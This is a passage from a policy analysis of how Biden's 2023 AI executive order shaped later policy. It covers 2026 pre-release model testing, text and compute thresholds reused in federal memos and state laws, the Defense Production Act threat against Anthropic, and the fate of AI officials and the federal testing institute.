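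Officials justified the testing on cybersecurity grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The order mentions the Biden administration only to claim credit for cutting the "bureaucratic constraints" it had placed on developers. This is weak evidence that Biden's policy had no influence, because a Trump official who had learned a great deal from it would have had good reason not to say so.

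Accounts of the private arguments are better evidence, since people had less need to say what would look good in public. Görgen reports that Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency, while Sacks and his allies saw it as a competitive asset to be protected from regulators. One source dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Nobody in these accounts argues that testing had worked well since 2024 and should be expanded, which is roughly the argument one would expect if the groundwork explanation were right. The accounts are second-hand and cover only a few conversations, so someone may have made that argument without it being reported.

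### Governments without the same history

If new abilities were enough to bring testing back, governments with no earlier testing policy should have reacted to Mythos in much the same way. According to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026), the EU was in contact with Anthropic about having the region's banks tested for weaknesses, which shows that Mythos also alarmed officials outside the US. But the EU is a poor test of this explanation, because it already had the AI Act and because testing banks' defences is different from reviewing a model before release.

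Semafor also cites a New York Times report that the White House modelled its plan on Britain's approach. This weakens the case for crediting the 2023 order, because it suggests that American officials could have found a working example abroad even if their own country had never had one. But Britain can't serve as the comparison, because it had its own testing institute throughout and never reversed the policy.

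Evidence from other countries only slightly supports the capabilities explanation, because no country is a close match for the US. The ideal comparison would be a country that hosts leading AI developers, had never tested their models and faced the same scare. Most countries have no such developers and so have little power to demand early access, and China began regulating generative AI in its own way in 2023.

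### A worked example

Probabilities can show how these observations combine. The figures here are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with them can substitute others.

Suppose someone is 40% confident in the groundwork explanation and 60% confident in the capabilities explanation. She then learns that the June order built on the existing agreements. She thinks this was 90% likely if the groundwork explanation is right, and still 60% likely if the capabilities explanation is right, since officials tend to use whatever is already there. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching likelihood gives 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. These are equal, so her confidence in the groundwork explanation rises to 50%.

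Next she learns that the order put the NSA in charge and did not mention the institute. She thinks this was 30% likely if the groundwork explanation is true and 60% likely if its rival is. She had given each explanation a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 and 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Her confidence in the groundwork explanation therefore falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or about 33%.

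She ends up close to where she began, and reasonable people would disagree mostly about the second step. Someone who thinks the NSA won its role through bureaucratic strength alone would consider the observation equally likely either way and stay at 50%. Evidence about why the drafters chose the NSA would therefore be more useful than further proof that they knew about the agreements. She should also be careful about adding more observations in the same way. Officials' public statements and the order's preamble, for example, probably came from the same people with the same message, so counting them separately would make her too confident.

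### Did acceptance build up or follow events?

The Overton window claim applies to more than a single order. If adopting a policy makes it seem normal, political acceptance of testing should have lasted through the quiet periods. If acceptance instead depends on events, it should have risen after each scare and then faded.

The events of May 2026 look more like a sudden change than a settled norm. About five weeks after the White House began treating Mythos as an emergency, a voluntary scheme that disclaimed any power to license models was still controversial enough that a few phone calls stopped it. If the policy had become normal, it would not have needed so much protection from the charge that it was regulation. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that voluntary review was the most this administration would accept, not a starting point for more.

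Yet other Republicans wanted to go further than Biden had. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from the president's movement asked him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. The 2023 order had probably not persuaded them. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the request to the movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley, which suggests that the range of politically acceptable policies can widen for reasons unrelated to past policy.

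Supporting testing was less of a change for Democrats. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models, and Görgen saw a bipartisan consensus forming. But that consensus is about early access for intelligence agencies, which is quite different from the public standards and civil rights safeguards in the 2023 order.

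The Hugging Face incident is a second test, because it came after the June order and so cannot have caused it. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, wrote on an effective altruism forum that the hack had "blown the Overton Window right open", but warned that the window might close again, as it had after the excitement over ChatGPT. On that view, the 2023 order was itself a product of an open window and did not keep the window from closing.

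Readers who replied to Leong's post disagreed about how far the news had spread. One said it was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another found that many people on Reddit disliked data centres but dismissed the hack as marketing for AI companies. This reader thought politicians had paid more attention, citing the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

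Polls would be better evidence of public opinion than these anecdotes, especially polls that used the same question about testing before October 2023, during 2025 and after July 2026. But public opinion is only indirect evidence of the Overton window, which concerns what politicians can support. Voters may favour testing for years without any politician taking it up, and a president may order it when most voters have never heard of it.

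The incident had less effect on the policy already under way. White House staff finished the framework after the hack became public, but the final copy gave companies no process for publicly reporting such incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Concern about the technology was growing by 10 September, when CBS News reported that the framework was still not public, but the document did not yet reflect that concern.

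The events of 2025 are better evidence that something lasted. Before the 2023 order, the US government had no institute for testing frontier models. In 2025 it kept the one it had since created and gave it work to do, even though the president opposed regulating AI and Mythos had not yet raised concerns. Acceptance of government testing had fallen since 2023, but not to its level before the order. However, the evidence for this is that officials chose to keep the institute, not that politicians changed what they were willing to argue for.

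### Causing, hastening and shaping

The groundwork explanation holds only if, without that groundwork, there would have been no order at all by the end of 2026. That seems unlikely, because two companies had models that could find serious flaws in widely used software, officials who favoured action described the danger in terms of national security, and the NSA and Britain could have supplied much of the expertise. But the evidence is too thin to rule the explanation out.

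Earlier policy could still have made the return quicker. Ten months passed between the signing of the 2023 order and the first testing agreements, while in 2026 the institute announced three more within weeks of Mythos. A government starting from nothing would have had to hire testers, settle how to protect companies' secrets and persuade developers to trust it. An emergency would have sped up that work, so earlier policy probably could not have saved much more than ten months, and may have saved far less. Any time saved would have let officials test models from more companies sooner, but the June order itself depended more on who had last spoken to the president.

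A few months can matter when models improve this fast. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which companies released six models that might have needed review. Without the institute, officials might have examined none of them before the public had access. This does not establish that examining them did any good, since neither the agreements nor the June order gave the government power to stop a release.

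The case for influence is strongest for the policy's design. The institute already relied on voluntary access to unreleased models, with evaluators from several agencies taking part, and the June order kept that basic design. But the design came from the agreements rather than from the 2023 order's reporting duty, which safety advocates had wanted most from that order and which did not return.

Biden's policy may even have made a reporting duty harder to revive. The June order's preamble attacks the previous administration's constraints and its third section disclaims licensing, which may be partly a reaction to what Republicans disliked about Biden's 2023 policy. If so, the lack of a reporting duty is a lasting harm of that policy and should be weighed against its benefits. But Sacks and his allies had their own reasons for opposing regulation, and the 60 Trump supporters who asked for compulsory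 testing do not seem to have been put off by its association with Biden.

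## Which rules and wording were reused after repeal

Text from Biden's AI policies reappeared in several documents after January 2025. The Trump administration's memo on federal AI use kept whole sentences from the Biden memo it replaced, and California and New York wrote the training-compute threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order into law. Some of this text is older than the order, however. The order had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, and when officials next threatened to use that law against an AI company, they wanted the company to drop its safeguards.

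### How to tell copying from common ancestry

*Text-reuse analysis* means comparing documents to find passages that one drafter probably took from another. In the simplest method, an analyst lists every sequence of three consecutive words in each text, counts the distinct sequences that appear in both, and divides by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined. Scores range from 0 for texts with no sequences in common to 1 for identical texts.

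Small edits can lower the score a lot in a short passage. The Biden budget office's memo M-24-10, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set safeguards for AI with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on people. Its replacement, M-25-21, deletes only the word "similarly" from that phrase. The original phrase contains five three-word runs and the shortened one contains four. Two of the seven distinct runs appear in both, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29.

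Alignment methods work better on edited text. Software lines up the two phrases word by word and scores them, for example by adding two points for each match and subtracting one for each gap. These phrases would then score 6 × 2 − 1 = 11 out of a possible 12. Cruder tools can miss edited text. According to Bill Sponsor's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks bills, the site's scanner finds only sections that match word for word.

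A high score shows that two texts are related, but not whether one was copied from the other, since both drafters may have copied something older. For example, both memos require agencies to share the software code they write unless certain laws prevent it, and both lists of those laws misname the Export Administration Regulations as the "Export Asset Regulations." A shared mistake is usually strong evidence of copying, and scholars have long used such mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from which. Trump's drafters could have copied this one from Biden's memo or from a 2016 memo on source code, which contains the same mistake and is cited in both later memos.

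M-24-10 and M-25-21 share another mistake that is better evidence of direct copying. Both require agencies to publish a summary of each waiver from the AI safeguards, "as well its justification", with the second "as" missing. The 2016 memo had no AI safeguards to waive, so the error in M-25-21 almost certainly came straight from M-24-10.

### The two memos on federal AI use

M-25-21's drafters were told to revise the old memo, as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) notes, and had only 60 days to do it. Under that deadline, keeping a sentence was easier than replacing it, so the copying does not show that anyone in the new administration admired the old text.

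| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | One at every agency | Kept | The 2023 order |
| Governance boards at large agencies | Deputy secretary chairs; at least two meetings a year | Kept, with no minimum number of meetings | The 2023 order |
| Public plans for complying with the memo | Every two years | Kept | A 2020 statute |
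| Inventories of AI uses | Yearly and public | Kept, with fewer details specified | Trump's December 2020 order and a 2022 statute |
| Minimum safeguards | For AI affecting rights or safety | Kept in part, for "high-impact" AI | Voluntary guidance that the 2023 order made compulsory for agencies |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them in writing | Kept almost word for word | M-24-10 |
| Tests for unequal performance, notices of adverse decisions, opt-outs | Required for AI affecting rights | Dropped | Mainly the 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* |

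The requirement for agencies to have a chief AI officer is the clearest example of a rule that survived repeal. M-24-10 cites the 2023 order as the source of the requirement, and M-25-21 directs each agency to "retain or designate" an officer, which implies that many already had one. At least 57 agencies did by July 2024, according to Brookings. M-25-21 lowers the minimum civil-service grade at smaller agencies from 15 to 14 and removes the officers' duty to promote equity. It also sets the council of chief AI officers to expire after five years unless the budget office extends it.

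Trump's December 2020 order had already told agencies to name officials responsible for carrying out its principles on AI, and M-24-10 gave those officials' duties to the chief AI officers. Without the 2023 order, agencies would probably still have had someone in charge of AI, though perhaps with less seniority and a narrower job. The officers themselves may not have stayed, because a new administration can keep a post and replace the person who holds it.

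The inventories predate the 2023 order, but M-24-10 required more detail in them. Agencies had to mark which uses could affect people's rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks, including the risk of unequal outcomes. The Defense Department did not have to list its uses individually but had to publish totals. M-25-21 leaves the details to later instructions and does not require the totals.

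#### Which safeguards survived

The 2023 order named six practices for the budget office to require where appropriate: consulting the public, checking data quality, looking for and reducing discrimination, telling people when agencies were using AI, monitoring systems in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions.

M-25-21 keeps M-24-10's requirements for data checks, monitoring and human review largely intact. It reduces consultation to an option for users and the public to send feedback. Agencies no longer have to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, or test whether a system works worse for some groups than others. But their impact assessments must still describe any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 also exempts small pilot projects, which M-24-10 did not.

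M-25-21 kept some of M-24-10's wording almost unchanged. M-24-10 defined the risks of AI by listing eight qualities that its use might undermine, including safety, fairness and lawfulness. M-25-21 repeats the list in the same order but omits "equitableness". The instructions for testing a product when the agency cannot see its code are also nearly identical, and both documents suggest "querying the AI service and observing the outputs".

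The six practices predate Biden's order, which attributed them to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and NIST's January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Trump's 2020 order had also required agencies to monitor their AI, and to fix or retire any that did not meet its principles. So both administrations drew on some of the same ideas, and M-25-21 might have included monitoring even if Biden had never issued an order.

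The order and M-24-10 set out a specific list of checks and a date after which agencies had to stop using systems that failed them. Brookings calls these the first binding government-wide safeguards. M-25-21 set a new deadline, one year after the memo was issued, but kept the rule that agencies must stop using systems that don't meet the minimum practices.

The waiver procedure is the best evidence that drafters copied text specific to M-24-10. Both memos let a chief AI officer excuse a system from a safeguard if applying it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Both require the officer to do so in writing, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and review it every year. Brookings describes public disclosure of waivers as new in 2025, but M-24-10 had already required it.

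#### Would there have been a memo anyway?

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the budget office to write a memo of this kind, and M-25-21 cites that requirement as the reason it was issued. Some government-wide memo on AI would therefore likely be in force today even if Biden had never signed the 2023 order.

But the law alone had not produced a memo. Its deadline passed in 2021, and the budget office published no draft until 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Officials must have written most of that draft before the signing, so the order cannot have prompted them to start, though it may have prompted them to finish. The order and the memo are better understood as parts of one project than as cause and effect.

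Trump's version keeps most of the procedures in M-24-10, although his officials presented it as a break with the past. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption of AI. Brookings argues that keeping the procedures protects the money agencies have spent on experts and oversight, and thinks it may eventually affect private companies too, because vendors rarely keep separate standards for government customers.

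The reuse of M-24-10 is therefore a lasting effect, but of limited value. The safeguards cover the government's own use of AI in matters such as benefits, policing and medical care. They don't cover companies training dangerous models, which was the main concern of many people who considered the 2023 order a victory.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The order's reporting threshold matters more to frontier developers. On 29 September 2025, eight months after the revocation, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most powerful models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase the order had used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same number.

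The phrase "integer or floating-point" is better evidence of copying than the number 10^26. Anyone choosing a round figure for the largest models of 2023 had only a few powers of ten to pick from, and could have reached 10^26 without having seen the order. The phrase is a less obvious choice because it covers two ways in which computers store numbers, while most people who discuss the size of AI models mention only floating-point operations, as the EU's AI Act does.

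Legislators may have taken the phrase from SB 1047, an earlier California bill, rather than directly from the order. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same wording, according to the Assembly staff analysis, and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* groups the two bills with New York's on scope, and notes that SB 53 left out the dollar threshold for training.

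The phrase most likely passed from the order to SB 1047 and then to SB 53. If so, it reached California before the order was revoked, and the revocation came too late to stop it spreading. The order still gets some credit, because SB 1047's drafters probably took the phrase from it. But crediting SB 53 in full to both the order and the vetoed SB 1047 would count the same influence twice.

The number may not have originated with the order either. In July 2023, three months before Biden signed it, Markus Anderljung and other AI governance researchers suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. The order's main contribution may have been to make the figure easier to defend, because it now came from an official act and not only a research paper.

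SB 53's stated justification came from legislative hearings and a report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned, according to the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An analysis from the California Legislature quotes the bill's supporters as saying that the same report recommended letting officials adjust the law's scope as technology changed. Legislators could have used this material to write a transparency law with a different threshold.

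The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that California's SB 53 copied from the order. If California had copied the EU's threshold instead, its law would have covered more models. Someone who wants broad coverage might see the choice of the higher threshold as a small lasting harm, while someone worried about burdens on smaller developers would see a benefit. Either way, the order's effect on SB 53 is the difference between these two versions of the law, which is much less than the value of the whole law.

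The threshold determines only who is covered. The states also did not copy the order's duty to report confidentially to the federal government. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The revocation may have led to the state laws by leaving a gap in federal policy. That effect would not be a benefit of Biden's order, because the gap would have been just as wide if he had never signed it.

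#### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have used the threshold in federal bills since the revocation. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed putting advanced AI under Energy Department oversight. Their bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

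The most detailed example is the FRONTIER Act, which developed from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. The bill had not become law by early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the "integer or floating-point" phrase, but its wording is closest to SB 53's. Unlike the 2023 order, both texts specify what the total includes, beginning with the original training run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely matched the states' definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk. The federal drafters seem to have modeled their text on SB 53, which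 Newsom called a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

The order deserves less credit with each round of copying. The FRONTIER Act's drafters had two state laws to work from and could have written much the same bill without looking at a revoked order. The bill also relies less on the threshold. Duties increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company enters the "large" tier with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in certain spending, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion respectively.

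When the Trump administration returned to testing new models in June 2026, it did not reuse the threshold of 10^26 training operations, but chose a classified one based on hacking ability. A threshold based on ability is probably a better indicator of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. But companies cannot work out for themselves whether a model has passed a classified threshold, as they could with a count of operations.

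### Rules that left less behind

#### The chip export rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was another early policy that used the order's compute threshold. It would have controlled the export of weights for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. But the Biden administration issued the rule before the order was revoked, so this was reuse within one administration.

Little of the Diffusion Rule seems to have passed into later policy, although its planned replacement was withdrawn, so there is no finished successor to compare with it. Much more of M-24-10 survived, because the budget office was revising a memo that agencies already followed. Commerce had little reason to preserve the wording of a rule that companies had never had to obey and that its own leaders had denounced. The department could still borrow ideas from the rule without saying so, and a comparison of texts would miss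 any that drafters had reworded.

#### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI never took effect, but more of it survived in the narrower act that replaced it in May 2026. The 2024 law would have required companies to tell people about adverse decisions and let them appeal to a human, and the new act requires notice and human review for certain automated decisions. Colorado therefore kept a right to notice like the one the federal government dropped when it replaced M-24-10.

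Apart from any reused wording, the 2024 law may have influenced the new act through its deadline. Its duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026, and blocking new legislation would have let them take effect, so companies that disliked them had a reason to accept a milder law. The federal court order that paused enforcement in April weakened this pressure but did not remove it, because the pause was temporary.

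Without the 2024 law, opponents of regulation could have defended the status quo, and Colorado might well have passed nothing. Colorado's experience is therefore stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the threshold copied into SB 53. It also suggests that a statute with a future start date can give its supporters bargaining power that an executive order cannot, because a president can cancel an order without offering anything in return.

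#### Facial recognition

Some governments have loosened bans on police use of facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image against a collection of photographs. Starting in July 2021, a Virginia law barred local and campus police from using it unless the legislature specifically approved. A year later the legislature allowed it for a list of purposes, such as identifying suspects, and required police departments that used it to publish annual reports. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 for investigations of violent crime, with a duty to report its use to the city council.

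The reporting duties seem to be a result of the bans. Police in New Orleans had used facial recognition before 2020 without any such duty, and supporters of lifting the ban needed to reassure the council members who had voted for it. But a government can require reports without first passing a ban, as Washington State did in 2020 when it made agencies publish accountability reports on facial recognition.

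The reporting duty in New Orleans also worked badly. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that police had received live alerts from a privately run network of facial recognition cameras for about two years. The city's rules did not allow this, and the department left the resulting arrests out of its reports to the council. Someone comparing the 2020 and 2022 ordinances would count the reporting duty as a gain in transparency, although the reports the council received were misleading for two years.

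### The Defense Production Act as a precedent

A precedent can be used by people its creators never had in mind. The 2023 order's reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, and Boak (2024) covered the start of that reporting in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. In the month the order was revoked, Mehra (2025) warned in *Executive Orders on AI* that it had "set a problematic precedent" for using the act to regulate AI. In that brief, written for the free-market Mercatus Center, she argues that the act exists to get essential goods produced and that collecting information about AI models goes beyond that purpose.

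Thirteen months later the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The company would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to give way, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the act to make the company adapt Claude to the military's needs.

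None of the officials whom Axios quoted mentioned the 2023 order. However, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an Associated Press explainer in Air Force Times, lists the order among past uses of the act. The officials' silence is weak evidence that the order played no part in their thinking, because they had political reasons not to credit Biden and had not yet needed to file a legal argument.

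#### How far the precedent reaches

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the order would have made it harder for Anthropic's lawyers to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. But the order used Title VII of the act, which lets the president gather information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the president make companies accept contracts and put them ahead of other work. Rozenshtein calls the move from Title VII to Title I "an enormous escalation".

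The precedent would therefore have helped the government with only the first step of its case. The government would still have had to show that the act can force a company to supply something it does not already sell. Commerce Department regulations generally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and courts have recently been sceptical of officials who claim broad powers under vague laws.

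Much would have depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model under a contract without Anthropic's restrictions, it could have argued that only the terms of sale were changing, and Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language slightly favours that view. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the result would have looked much more like a new product. The Associated Press's expert said either demand would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA".

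Hegseth also had better precedents than Biden's 2023 order. Mehra recounts that in his first term, Trump used Title I of the Defense Production Act to make General Motors and other companies produce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hegseth threatened the same kind of compulsion, though Trump's orders were for a physical product. The administration could have made this threat even if the 2023 order had never existed.

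The Pentagon carried out its other threat and blacklisted Anthropic, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That decision did not settle whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to change its model. The threat to use the act may still have mattered. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if a company would give in rather than risk losing, although Anthropic did not give in.

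#### Who can use it next

The dispute may have made the act harder for Democrats to use again. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the act to mobilise economic and industrial resources for emergencies and national security. Mehra had made a similar argument against Biden. The senators could still support a reporting duty under Title VII, because asking for information is much milder than dictating how a product works, but opponents of such a duty could now quote them.

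Republicans have a similar problem, because many had called Biden's reporting duty "overreach" and Hegseth's threat, as Rozenshtein notes, went far beyond it. A future president who wants test results from AI companies could cite both episodes as evidence that each party accepts some use of the act on AI. Supporters of the 2023 order would benefit from that use of the precedent. But the same president could also use it to demand a model without its safeguards, and the order's supporters have no say in which demand the president makes.

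## What became of the officials and the testing institute

A later government can copy an old rule from its published text, but the skill of running a programme stays with the people who ran it. The 2023 order brought AI specialists into federal agencies and required each agency to put someone in charge of AI. If advocates are right that personnel carry lasting value, many of these people should now be doing useful work better than anyone else would have. The testing institute is a separate case because it kept operating after January 2025, though its name, leadership and openness changed.

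### The hiring drive and the dismissals

The order's hiring drive sought people who could build and monitor AI systems, train other staff, or advise on AI's legal and social effects. In April 2024 the task force in charge projected 750 hires by September 2025, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Federal News Network reported that the government had hired more than 200 AI experts through programmes such as the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team, and the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps. The 750 also included people in "AI-enabling" jobs, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the drive's shortfall.

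Agencies were already recruiting people for AI work before the order. Brookings analysed federal job listings and found that the number of technical jobs listing AI skills rose from zero in 2016 to 318 in 2024, about 9% of all technical jobs. Only about a quarter of the AI-specific listings dated from 2024 or later. The order probably sped up an existing trend, and some of the people hired under it would have joined the government anyway.

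New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one year but two in some posts, during which an agency can dismiss them much more easily. Mass dismissals began in February 2025, less than sixteen months after Biden signed the order. Anyone who had started within the previous year was still on probation, as was everyone hired since the order into a post with a two-year period. Brookings concluded that many of the recent AI hires were still on probation. Dismissals and resignations shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000 people, but Brookings does not report how many of them were hired through the drive.

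More experienced technologists lost their jobs too. The administration closed 18F, a small digital team inside the government's purchasing agency. It also turned the U.S. Digital Service, which had brought AI experts into government, into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency. Elon Musk led this effort to cut costs and staff during its first four months.

President Trump made these dismissals because he wanted a smaller workforce, and he would presumably have dismissed people even if he had left the order in place. The dismissals still show a weakness in the personnel argument, because employees hired late in one presidency are the easiest for the next president to remove. The people who left kept their skills and may be using them elsewhere, but the government no longer benefits directly.

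The Trump administration later started its own recruitment drive, the U.S. Tech Force, which offers fixed-term jobs. Brookings thinks it will help but will not repair the damage. Rehiring people who had learned their work under the 2023 order would be good evidence for the personnel claim, but if the Tech Force mostly hired newcomers, the government has paid twice to develop the same skills.

### Where chief AI officers went

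The post of chief AI officer survived the revocation, but many of the first people to hold it have left. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, an October 2026 study of 27 former officers, found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers.

This is unsurprising given how agencies filled the post. The budget office let them give the title to an existing executive, as Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024) reported, and by late May 2024 all 24 major agencies and dozens of smaller ones had named someone. Travis Hoppe is a fairly typical example. He studied protein folding at the National Institutes of Health, moved into data analysis there, and led data science at a statistics centre before becoming the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He is now chief AI officer at the company GroundVue, according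 to GovCIO Media & Research's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. The federal post may have helped him get that job, but he had been moving towards this kind of work for years.

The Brookings finding gives advocates some support, because if most former officers continued in similar work, what they learned in the post is probably still relevant to it. But the finding also suggests that they would have done similar work without the post, which makes it harder to credit the 2023 order with their later achievements.

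A career path is also a crude measure of what someone learned. An officer who had to shut down a system that failed its safety checks might stay in the same sort of job but do it better. Another might have held the title while spending most of the week on other work. GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* found that at least 10 of the 15 cabinet departments had one person covering more than one of their chief technology roles.

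The chief AI officer's job has also changed. Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, says the Biden administration created the council of chief AI officers to coordinate how agencies governed AI, whereas the Trump administration aims to speed up adoption. Someone appointed in 2025 may therefore have learned much less about managing risks than someone appointed in 2024 with the same title.

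### Officials who joined AI companies

By 3 August 2026 at least 98 senior Biden officials had gone to work for AI companies or joined their boards, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, searched for former officials at AI companies and checked their work histories against professional biographies and government records. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

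The count includes senior staff from across the executive branch, not only those who worked on AI policy. Its definition of an AI company also includes chip makers, lobbying groups, investment firms that back AI start-ups, and consultancies with AI clients. An official who spent four years on trade and then joined a consultancy with AI clients could be counted without having worked on the 2023 order. The total is therefore a poor guide to what happened to the people who carried out the order.

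The tracker also doesn't give the total number of officials from which its 98 were drawn. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, so if all 98 had been political appointees, they would amount to roughly 2% of those posts. The true share is uncertain because some of the 98 may have been career staff and the searches probably missed people. The tracker also doesn't include officials from other administrations for comparison. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reported in July that Barbaccia, President Trump's federal chief information officer, was leaving to return to Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. One case proves little about rates, but it illustrates that officials of both parties make such moves for reasons unconnected with Biden's order.

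Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, criticizes these hires as one of the industry's tools for winning lax rules and lucrative contracts. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed some career officials out, but argues that they could have found work outside both AI and government relations.

On a more favourable interpretation, companies building dangerous technology need people who understand what a government worries about. A former official who had read developers' safety reports might notice a gap in a company's own testing. They could also explain the reasons for an agency's requests to colleagues, which might make voluntary testing go more smoothly.

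Which interpretation is right depends mostly on the new job. Someone who leaves the testing institute to look for dangerous abilities in a company's models is still using the skill for much the same purpose, but someone who becomes a lobbyist may use inside knowledge to weaken the next set of rules. If the 2023 order gave them that knowledge, their lobbying counts against the order's lasting value. A tally of job descriptions would be more useful than a list of names and employers, which cannot distinguish the two cases.

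The tracker mainly covers people likely to hold power in a future Democratic administration. Advocates see their possible return to government as one benefit, because they could bring back experience gained under Biden. The Revolving Door Project worries that they would also bring their new employers' interests. Both could happen, and the balance would depend on the next administration's conflict-of-interest rules.

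### The testing institute under three names

The Commerce Department announced the testing institute within days of the 2023 order, although the order never mentions it. The institute has been part of NIST throughout. NIST's announcements from the institute's first years and its list from June 2026 show how the institute's public work changed.

| Name | Period | Examples of public work |
|---|---|---|
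| AI Safety Institute | 2023 to June 2025 | Draft guidance on managing risks for developers; joint tests with its British counterpart; an international network of similar institutes |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Evaluations of Chinese models; a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined; an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI |
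| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities |

The first name change dropped the word "safety", and the second adopted "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute's work changed less than its name did. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the institute who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden.

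Competition with China became a larger part of the institute's public role. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged the model, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

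#### Money and staff

Congress gives the institute $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put the US institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and said the British institute had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

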